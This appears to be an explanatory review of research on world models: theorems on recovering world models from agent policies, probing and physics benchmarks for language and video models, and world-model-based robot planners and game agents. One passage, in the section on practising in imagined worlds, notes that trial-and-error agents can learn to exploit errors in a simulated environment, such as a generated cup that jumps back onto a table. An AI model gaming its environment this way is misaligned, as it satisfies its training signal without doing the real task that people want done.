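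At short depths the guarantee is useless. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound at *n* = 3 is 0.53, and always guessing 0.5 would guarantee a smaller error. The bound is also loose for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the permitted error at *n* = 500 is about 0.002, twice the probability, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no bound on the transition probabilities. For example, a robot whose only goal is to have the cup upright after the next push has to pick the best push, but it would pick the same one whether that push worked 95% or 5% of the time.

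Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions and meant the bound guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

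However, these agents planned with explicit models. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, and that decent average performance may be enough. It did not test whether a model can also be recovered from agents without a built-in one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and some cannot observe their whole environment, as when a robot cannot see inside an opaque cup. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, the proof requires *δ* < 1/2. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin between the two alternatives and carry out the chosen one as well as possible. It would always do at least half as well as the best policy, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices.

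Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Twenty pushes have over a million possible sequences of outcomes, and an "at most *k*" goal may permit many of them. Each of his goals permits only two sequences, such as 58 upright pushes in a row or a single spill. If *P* is 0.95, a perfect agent chooses the 58 upright pushes, which have a probability of 0.051, over the spill, which has a probability of 0.050. If the goal required 59 upright pushes instead, the agent would choose the spill. The observer can estimate *P* from where the agent switches, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in Theorem 1.

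The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its opening move, the agent can act at random and will eventually make every required attempt. It needs knowledge only to choose its opening move, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which all states look alike would not need to know the transition probabilities.

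His proof also shows a weakness of the original theorem. The test goals are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that handles them all well must know the probabilities. Someone who carries cups all day without spilling might be bad at judging whether 18 or 19 out of 20 pushes will succeed. But ordinary decisions often involve a similar comparison. For example, the maintenance robot has to weigh its chance of repairing the machine against its chance of finding an engineer.

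Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, deal with hidden states differently. They assume that an observer can restart the environment and recreate the same history, in order to query the agent repeatedly from the same point. This is easy in a video game but seldom possible in physical settings such as a kitchen. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting approximate restarts adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

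### Uneven skill and changing environments

An agent may be excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable for a large class of imperfect agents whose policies are deterministic and depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed it on some goal at some depth. Richens and colleagues point out that their estimate becomes arbitrarily accurate as the depth *n* grows, provided the agent's failure rate stays below a fixed limit under 1, but these agents cannot keep meeting that condition.

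Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this gives about 0.044 instead of the 0.11 from Theorem 1. By *n* = 500 the advantage has almost vanished, because the second term does not shrink as *n* grows. To certify a transition, the tester must also already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or records, so the method is more useful for checking where an agent is reliable than for discovering how the world works.

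In one demonstration, an agent with a patchy model planned routes through a maze of 625 cells. When Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. So an agent may know only the parts of the world that its successful routes depend on.

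All these results concern new goals in an unchanging environment. LeCun's argument was about new situations, and a theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024 comes closer to it. They showed that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. For example, a robot that controls a building's heating could reach every goal there if it knew how likely each of its actions was to lead to each combination of room temperature and thermometer reading. But if someone held a match to the thermometer, the robot would also need to know that the room temperature causes the reading and not the other way round.

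An agent that moves between environments must also remember which one it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that have to work this out from experience. Imagine two tables that look identical, one slippery and one sticky. The same task requires a gentle push on the slippery table and a hard push on the sticky one. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible on both tables must have a different memory on each when it reaches the decisive push. The memory might contain only "slippery" or "sticky", which is far from a full model. An observer can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities if the memory also lets the agent estimate how well it would do on additional goals that test one-step predictions.

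### What follows for the dispute

The theorems support the necessity claim for agents that meet the conditions. They apply even to an agent made up of a huge number of disconnected rules of thumb. If the rules prescribe good first actions for all the test goals, an observer can compute the transition probabilities from them, so the rules together contain a world model.

However, this is a model only in a weak sense. Li and colleagues require a simple function that reads the model off a network's internal activity, whereas Richens and colleagues recover theirs through a long series of queries to the policy. Someone who prefers Li and colleagues' criteria can accept the theorem and still deny that the rulebook has a world model.

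It is also unclear whether AGI would have to meet the conditions. A system could match people across most intellectual tasks and still fail badly on some goals of depth 500, as people surely would. The experiment gives some reason to think good average performance is enough, but it used only a tiny environment.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models* and concluded in its lay summary that there is "no capability without understanding". That conclusion is too strong, because Theorem 2 describes agents that are optimal at immediate tasks without a world model. The later title, *General agents contain world models*, better fits the proof, which shows only that the policy encodes the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan,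 and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

They also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods and favours explicit models, because learning a model is unavoidable. But one could equally conclude that designers need not build a model if training on goals produces one. Zhu describes how a single system can learn both to predict the world and to choose actions, without a separate model for each. Explicit models may still need less data or make planning easier, but testing this requires building and comparing agents.

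The theorems also do not establish that a world model is sufficient for competence, since they show only that a competent agent must have one. In a small finite environment, one can in principle use an accurate model to compute a good policy for any well-defined goal, but in a large one the computation may be infeasible. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a world model and still fail because it plans badly.

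The route claim remains open too, because Theorem 1 applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including one built on a language model. Such agents will fail at many long tasks if LeCun is right that they cannot learn to predict the effects of their actions. But if they succeed at a wide enough range of long tasks, they have learned a world model even though nobody built one into them.

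## Laboratory tests of what language and video models know about the world

The theorems do not establish whether networks trained in practice contain world models. Researchers test this by looking inside a network, or by checking its predictions in cases where a shortcut would fail. In the best-known early experiments, researchers gave small networks a narrow task so that they knew exactly what a correct model of the "world" would contain.

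### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used for language on 20 million randomly generated games. The network saw only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move. After training, its preferred move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Memory could not explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that began with the fourth.

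To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to tell from the main network's internal activity whether a given square was empty, black or white. They recorded this activity after each move as a list of 512 numbers. On new games the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. With an untrained main network it was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the information came from training. A linear probe, which can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, was wrong more than 20% of the time.

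A network can carry information that it never uses, so the researchers also adjusted the network's activity in the middle of a game until the probe's output indicated that a particular disc had changed colour. In 1,000 such cases, they compared the moves the network then predicted as legal with the moves that were legal on the altered board. There were about 2.7 mismatches per case without the adjustment and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no real game could produce. This is stronger evidence than the theorem on extracting models from behaviour can provide, because it shows that the network's predictions depend on its record of the board.

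### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks learned to produce turn-by-turn directions from a starting point to a destination, and nearly every turn they proposed was possible. But a network that has learned the street map should also accept the same continuations for two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination, and it should distinguish routes that lead to different junctions. The networks often failed these tests. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

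The researchers then simulated closed roads by overriding the network's choice at some turns and forcing it to take a different legal street. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random wanderings handled the detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes. Shortest routes provide little evidence of what happens after a wrong turn, so part of the failure came from the training data.

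In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to predict forces. After this training, its predicted forces were badly wrong, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Three leading language models of the time, given some correct force values in the prompt, did not use Newton's law to predict the others either.

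A planet moves along a smooth curve, so a network trained to predict its next position can get nearly the right answer by continuing the curve, without using Newton's law or representing any force. The result shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the mechanism, but it does not show that training on prediction can never produce that knowledge.

These experiments used small networks trained on one kind of sequence, whereas large language models are trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of countless everyday events. Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, asked multimodal language models multiple-choice questions about pictures of levers, balancing objects and objects in motion. Overall accuracy in the three areas ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 85%. On questions about centre of mass, GPT-4o scored 37.5% and the later GPT-5 scored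 70%. In a test on videos cited by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, the newer GPT-5.5 answered 64.6% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 88.4% of the questions about objects. A wrong answer in such tests may come from misreading the picture rather than from not knowing how a lever works.

### Video models outside their training range

A video generator has to show what happens next, so its output is easier to compare with a law of motion. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained generators from scratch on simple simulated scenes of balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. They wrote the simulator, so they could choose exactly which speeds and sizes were in the training data.

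The balls moved almost perfectly within the training range. Outside it, the errors were at least ten times as large, and neither more data nor bigger networks solved the problem. In one experiment, the generators were trained only on slow and fast balls. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to drift towards one of the speeds seen in training. The generators seemed to copy a similar training example, with similarity in colour mattering more than size, speed or shape. When the test combined familiar objects in new ways, training on videos that covered more combinations cut the share of physically abnormal results from 67% to 10%.

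### How a physics score works

Commercial video models learn from vast amounts of footage, so people outside the company cannot tell what lies outside their training range. Testers instead ask the models to generate videos of physics experiments. In a paper dated 7 October 2026, Gao and colleagues set 40 such tasks, from free fall to melting ice, and gave each model a first frame and a description of how the experiment begins. Eight models each made four videos per task, or 1,280 in all.

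One task shows two pendulums of different lengths. The square of a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing there and back, is proportional to its length. If one pendulum is four times as long as the other, it should therefore take twice as long to swing. Software follows the weights through the video, counts the frames per swing and calculates the error

*e* = | (*T*₁/*T*₂)² / (*L*₁/*L*₂) − 1 |,

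where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the periods and *L*₁ and *L*₂ the lengths. Only ratios appear in the formula, so the software needs neither the true size of the pendulums nor the true speed of the video. The measurement then earns a score of 1/(1 + *e*/0.2).

If the longer pendulum in a generated video takes 1.9 times as long to swing as the shorter one, instead of twice as long, *e* is about 0.10 and the score is 0.67. If both pendulums take the same time, as if length made no difference, *e* is 0.75 and the score is still 0.21.

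A task's total score combines two scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100. The physics score, which is the average of the task's measurements, makes up 85% of the total. The other 15% is a consistency score from an AI model that checks whether the objects stay visible and keep their identity. If the consistency score is below 80, the physics score counts as zero. If the period were the only measurement and the consistency score were 90, the nearly correct video would get 71 points in total and the video that ignores length would get 31.

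The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. As the worked example shows, a model can earn up to 15 points on a task just by producing a coherent video, and it loses many points for small errors in measurement. Seedance's score therefore does not mean that it obeys the laws of physics 58% of the time.

Scores also varied widely between tasks. All eight models scored above 93 on a task about connected vessels, in which water stands at the same height. On the free-fall task, every video passed the consistency check, but the average total was only 26.61. At least 12 of those points must have come from consistency, so the average physics score was no higher than about 17. The models can show a ball falling, but they fail to make the distance it falls grow with the square of the time.

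Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 animations made to obey the laws, which got an average physics score of 97.53. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 917 pairs of videos. The software agreed with a reference rater about which video was more physically correct, or that the two were equal, 51.6% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time. Because people disagree so often, the software's low agreement rate is weak evidence against it, and it is better to measure motion where possible.

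### Comparisons with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, an older benchmark, tests video models by having them continue a video and comparing the result with real footage. Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, describes continuing a video as what these models do best. The benchmark has 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. Each clip lasts eight seconds, and the model must generate the last five. Depending on its type, the model receives either the preceding footage or only the frame at the three-second mark, usually with a description.

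In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found serious flaws in this test. Of the 198 clips that models have to continue, 69 had unclear descriptions, some of them false. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when the brush was turning and the platform was still. In 59 clips, movements unrelated to the experiment affected the score. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movements and gave every clip equal weight. These corrections changed the ranking of the six models they tested, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

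A generated clip gets a perfect corrected score if it matches the first filmed take as well as the second take does. The second take sets the standard because even a real experiment never repeats exactly. The score averages four measures: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how far the pixels differ. For example, if the area of movement in a generated clip overlaps that in the first take by 30%, and the two real takes overlap by 60%, the clip gets 50 points for the first measure.

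Among models that started from a single frame, xAI's Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8 points. It scored 52.7 for where things moved but 21.4 for where and when they moved, so it often put movement in the right place at the wrong time. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 26.5. With the old descriptions, it scored 15.7 in April 2026, compared with 40.6 in a single run in October 2025. A score for an online product can therefore be out of date within months, even if the product keeps its name.

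In October 2026 the Californian company Odyssey claimed 66.1 points for its model Odyssey-3 Pro. The Chinese news report *66.1 分登顶*, from IT之家, presents this as the highest score on record. But Inc. Russia reports that the score came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight generated videos for each task. The benchmark's rules require four runs for a record. Without selection, the average of four runs was 63.37.

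Choosing among several attempts raises a score even when the model has not improved. Suppose a model's videos for the same task vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A selector that always found the best of eight would add about 7 points to the average, whereas Odyssey gained 2.7. A robot could use this method too, if the selector did not need to know the real outcome, but it would have to generate eight videos for each one it used. A fair comparison would also allow other models eight attempts.

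Even 63.37 is not comparable with Grok's 34.8, because Odyssey-3 Pro was given the video-to-video test, which starts from footage of the scene already in motion. The models that started from a single frame had a harder task, since a still image of a rolling ball does not show how fast it is rolling.

Scoring a model against a single recording can also penalise a correct prediction. A pencil balanced on its tip can fall either way, but a model that shows it falling left loses points if the real pencil fell right. A good simulator should produce each outcome as often as it occurs in reality. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* proposes a test of this calibration and concludes that today's best models are far from passing it. Odyssey sells world models and designed the test itself, but the conclusion is unfavourable to its own industry.

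The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported on 11 November that PAN 2, a successor to the PAN model, had achieved "advanced results" on several benchmarks, including tests of physical consistency and causal coherence. The report gave no figures. The developers have released the model's weights and code, so others can test it.

### Human ratings and untrained abilities

Human judgement is still useful for events that are hard to measure automatically, such as splashing water. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate 2,000 videos from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters judged each video on whichever of 13 physical laws applied to it. Wan 2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for first place with an overall score of 3.28, and the weakest model got 2.56. Wan did slightly better with solid objects, and Veo did better with fluids and light.

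PhyGround's descriptions tell the model what should happen, for example that a ball rolls to the edge of a table and falls off, whereas those in Physics-IQ Verified must not give away the outcome. Lin and colleagues had a good reason to state the outcome, since a ball may well stop before the edge and raters need to know what to look for. But a model can then do well by depicting an event it has been told about, which requires less of a world model than predicting the event.

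In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3 for abilities it had not been specifically trained to have. They gave the model a picture and an instruction, and treated the resulting video as its answer. For a maze, the video had to show an object moving along the corridors to the exit. On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 could also trace the outlines of objects, separate them from their background and complete symmetrical patterns, although systems trained for such tasks were often better.

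A maze counted as solved if any one of ten videos solved it. This rule is more generous than Odyssey's selection, because the testers chose the correct video by checking the answer. Veo 3 still did much better than Veo 2 under the same rule, which supports the idea that a model can pick up general visual skills by learning to generate video. The training footage may have included mazes, so "untrained" means only that nobody trained Veo 3 specifically for this task.

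### Shortcuts, and knowledge that a test misses

Seedance's results with melting ice show how a model might succeed without understanding. When floating ice melts in a glass of fresh water, the water level stays the same, and Seedance scored 95.61 on this task. When the ice contains a stone, the level falls, because the stone displaces less water after it sinks than it did while the ice held it up. All eight models got a physics score of zero on this second task. A model that always keeps the water level constant would pass the first test and fail the second, and the first result doesn't rule out that Seedance does this.

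Failure can be equally hard to interpret. *Apple-π* (2026) divides mechanics problems into reading the scene, choosing the law and predicting the motion. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1. Another video model, VBVR-Wan2.2, scored 0.923 for copying the numbers in the scene but 0.001 for choosing the right formula from four options, where random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The model had to answer by generating a video that ended with the formula written on a white background, so its formula score probably reflects an inability to answer in this form. Its low score for predicting the motion, 0.201, is better evidence about its physics.

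The Othello network is a clearer case of a test missing a representation that was there. Linear probes had failed to find the board, which suggested that the network stored it in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes were about 99% accurate. The network did have a simple representation of the board, but it was based on whose disc was on each square rather than on the colours the first researchers had tested for.

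In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish knowledge of a physical law from knowledge of the situation. They further trained six existing video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded only accurate video, with no penalty for breaking a physical law. Before this training, none of the models could produce a normal swing.

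Afterwards, all six reproduced resonance, the strong swinging that occurs when the shaking matches the lamp's own rhythm. Five also kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod allows and made wide swings take longer than narrow ones. The difference in timing is subtle, as a lamp on a one-metre rod takes about 2.01 seconds to swing there and back from an angle of 10 degrees and 2.15 seconds from 60 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos. The model Wan also simulated rods shorter and longer than any in its training correctly, rather than treating them as the nearest familiar length, as the generators of Kang and colleagues might have done.

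Yet when the test began with a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the model Hunyuan generated video in which the lamp hung motionless in the air. When given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing correctly. It could not infer from one unfamiliar picture that the lamp was at rest and about to fall. A tester who had used only that picture would have wrongly concluded that Hunyuan had learned nothing about pendulums.

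These results are the best evidence so far that a generative model can learn a law of motion from video alone, but the conditions were favourable, with a fixed camera, a black background and extra training on the kind of motion tested. Sudden events remained difficult. When Li, Wang and colleagues also trained Wan on a rocking block, the block in its videos lost only about a third as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor.

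The earthquake study also comes closer than the other video tests to testing a world model defined as something that predicts the effects of actions. Most of the benchmarks test predictions of how a scene will unfold without intervention. Li, Wang and colleagues halved, stopped or replaced the shaking midway through a video and checked whether the lamp responded as it should. In Wan's videos, it did in 60 of 63 cases.

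## How agents that plan with world models perform, and how their rivals do

A prediction helps an agent only if it leads to a better action. The claim that explicit world models will reach AGI sooner than extended language models therefore depends on how well agents of each kind act and how fast they are improving.

### Choosing an action by imagining the result

In 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that controls a robot arm. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) kept the encoder of Meta's latent video model fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included the arm's movements but no labels for the task or for success. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor that plans in the same way.

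An operator first gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as the cup standing on a shelf. The encoder turns this picture into a list of numbers, *g*, and turns the current camera image into another list. The planner then draws many random sequences of movements. For each sequence, the predictor computes a rollout that ends in a list *ẑ*. The cost of the sequence is

‖*ẑ* − *g*‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. If each list had only two numbers and the goal were (2, 9), a sequence ending at (5, 7) would cost 3 + 2 = 5, and one ending at (3, 8) would cost 1 + 1 = 2.

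The planner keeps the best-scoring sequences of movements, draws new ones that resemble them, and scores those too. It repeats this search, known as the cross-entropy method, for several rounds. The robot then carries out only the first movement of the best sequence and plans again from a new picture, as in LeCun's design.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent model, took about 16 seconds to choose each movement. When Assran and colleagues ran the search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video, choosing each movement took about 4 minutes. Cosmos also scored only 80 imagined futures in each of ten rounds, while V-JEPA 2-AC scored 800, so Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per future and V-JEPA 2-AC about 2 milliseconds. For planning, at least, this supports LeCun's complaint that predicting pixels wastes effort.

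Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings. It always moved the arm to the given position. On tasks with a cup or a box, its success rates ranged from 25% to 80%, compared with 0% to 70% for Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. To help the planner pick up an object and put it elsewhere, the researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked.

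### Larger models on real robots

Zholus and colleagues trained versions of RoboJEPA with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training data came from 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours with recorded actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The researchers wanted to be able to forecast what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it. If *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest prediction error at each budget followed the curve

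*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*).

*E* is the error that no amount of computing removes. In an ordinary scaling law *γ* is zero, and every tenfold increase in *C* shrinks the removable error by the same factor. Here *γ* was positive, so each tenfold increase removes a larger share than the last. On the curve for real-robot recordings, the removable error falls by 46% between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations and by 67% between 10²² and 10²³. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger models better than three alternative formulas did, though those models had little removable error left. The researchers judge their models close to saturation and expect further progress to require more varied robot data, which is expensive to collect.

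Models with lower prediction error also planned better. In a simulated kitchen, models learned to reach a position at about 10²⁰ operations and to steer around an obstacle between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

The researchers also ran two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, on a real robot arm. These models build on a network trained on images and text, and learn from demonstrations to turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. They have no separate part that predicts the outcome. The table gives the success rates.

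| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

The planner won on the two simpler tasks and lost on the hardest. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since the systems differ in their training and in how they receive the goal. They suspect that the language-based models failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the demonstrations, most of which show picking and placing. Giving the goal as a picture avoids that problem, but in these tests an operator had to make the picture by running the robot through a set motion, placing the object in position by hand and photographing the result. A person who asks a robot to put the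 cup away would expect it to work out what the finished scene looks like without being shown.

### Good predictions and bad plans

A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so a model that is accurate on average can still lead it to a bad action. One example is LeWorldModel, a small JEPA published in 2026 that learns its encoder and predictor together from recorded images and actions. It succeeds in 98% of trials in a standard simulated test where a disc has to push a large T-shaped block to a target. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), Strohm, Wagner and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on scenes with several small objects, one of which had to go to a coloured zone, and it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. A hand-written controller that knew the exact positions succeeded in 82%.

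If an encoder leaves the cup out of its description of the table, the predictor can be right every time by forecasting no change, which leaves little error for training to correct. But every push then gets the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing one. In the new scenes, random actions changed only 0.37% of the picture at each step, so leaving out the disc and the objects reduced the model's accuracy very little. LeWorldModel's safeguard against collapse makes the descriptions vary, but it does not ensure that they vary with the things the robot can move.

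Strohm and colleagues repaired the model by adding a small network during training. It predicted which action the disc had taken from the encoder's descriptions before and after a step, so the encoder had to keep whatever the action had changed. Overall success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the actions so that the encoder could learn nothing from the predictions. Most of the gain came from trials in which the disc only had to move itself to a zone, where it now succeeded 99% of the time. It succeeded in 24% of straight pushes, but moving in one fixed direction already solved 20% of those. It succeeded in 16% of pushes that needed steering and in none of the hardest ones.

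Planning also fails when a model has been trained only on short predictions. The first RoboJEPA models were trained on rollouts of just two steps, and on the obstacle task a model with 300 million parameters scored better than one with a billion. After Zholus and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and added sharper images, larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

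Even with a good model, the planner has to find a suitable sequence of actions among an enormous number of possible ones. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) address this by training a policy together with the world model. The policy proposes several sequences, and the planner adjusts each one in whatever direction improves its predicted outcome. Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with random search. On a robot transport task, the rates were 83.3% and 2.8%. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times as fast. When the researchers moved the goal 100 steps away, LeWAM's average success rate on four tasks was 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

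LeWAM's advantage comes partly from imitation, since its policy learns from recorded actions, some of them by experts. Its design is closer to LeCun's pairing of habit with deliberate planning than to a world model with only a search procedure. Fu and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. On physical robots they ran the policy alone, and it performed about as well as established methods.

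### Practising in imagined worlds

An agent can also practise inside a world model and then act without planning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The model learned most of what the keys and mouse do from about 100 hours of recordings that included the player's inputs. The agent first imitated the human players, then improved by trial and error inside the model's predictions, without playing the real game during training.

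The hardest goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and requires making a series of tools in the right order. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, in 29% of its attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning only from recordings. This shows that practice inside a world model can transfer to the actual game over very long tasks, although the agent usually failed and Minecraft is itself a simulation with simple rules.

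Google DeepMind hopes to provide such practice for many environments at once with Genie 3, which it presented in August 2025, and its successors. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version in October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The Indian Express reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before (*What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*). A Gemini language model plans what should happen and checks the frames, so a leading product of world-model research already depends on an LLM.

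DeepMind has tried this combination on robot tasks. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that a robot's developers could rehearse a situation before trying it in reality. The company also proposes using the generated worlds to train SIMA, its game-playing agent. These reports give no success rates for robots or agents trained this way, so it is not yet clear how much the training helps.

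TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* quotes Google calling generated environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", but objects that an agent trained in a simulation with wrong physics may become good at problems that exist only there. The objection is serious because trial-and-error learning rewards an agent for exploiting mistakes in its environment. For example, if a cup that falls in a generated kitchen sometimes jumps back onto the table, the agent has less reason to keep cups away from the edge.

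It may also be hard to tell the agent whether it has succeeded. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether a cup is upright. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six whose systems let a program query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model is running. For the rest, a trainer would have to judge success from the generated pictures, for instance with another AI model, which can make mistakes.

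The start-up Odyssey reports more concrete results for Odyssey-3, the model whose physics score depended on a selection method. Odyssey connects the model to a small controller that turns its predictions into commands. According to Inc. Russia, a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough for the system to operate several robot arms, which corrected failed grasps even though the demonstrations contained no failed grasps. A controller trained on about two hours of the video game *GTA V* could also play *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. If independent tests confirm these results, they will be good evidence that a general world model reduces the data needed for each new task, but so far only the company itself has demonstrated them.

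### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

If LeCun is right that language-based agents cannot predict what their actions will do, they should do badly in unfamiliar environments. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games on a grid of coloured squares. The agent gets no instructions, so to win it has to find out by trial what each action does and work out what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules. People can solve all the games.

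The score also depends on efficiency. Each completed level scores (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions a human reference player needed and *a* is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for that level, so a very low total can come from completing levels inefficiently as well as from failing them.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the games came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If Astra had completed every level equally efficiently, that score would mean it needed about 26% more actions than the reference player.

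Both figures come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can consult. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the limited material it can consider at once. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. Since the model was the same in both tests, its lower score on the standard harness was probably due mainly to trouble keeping track of what it had found out.

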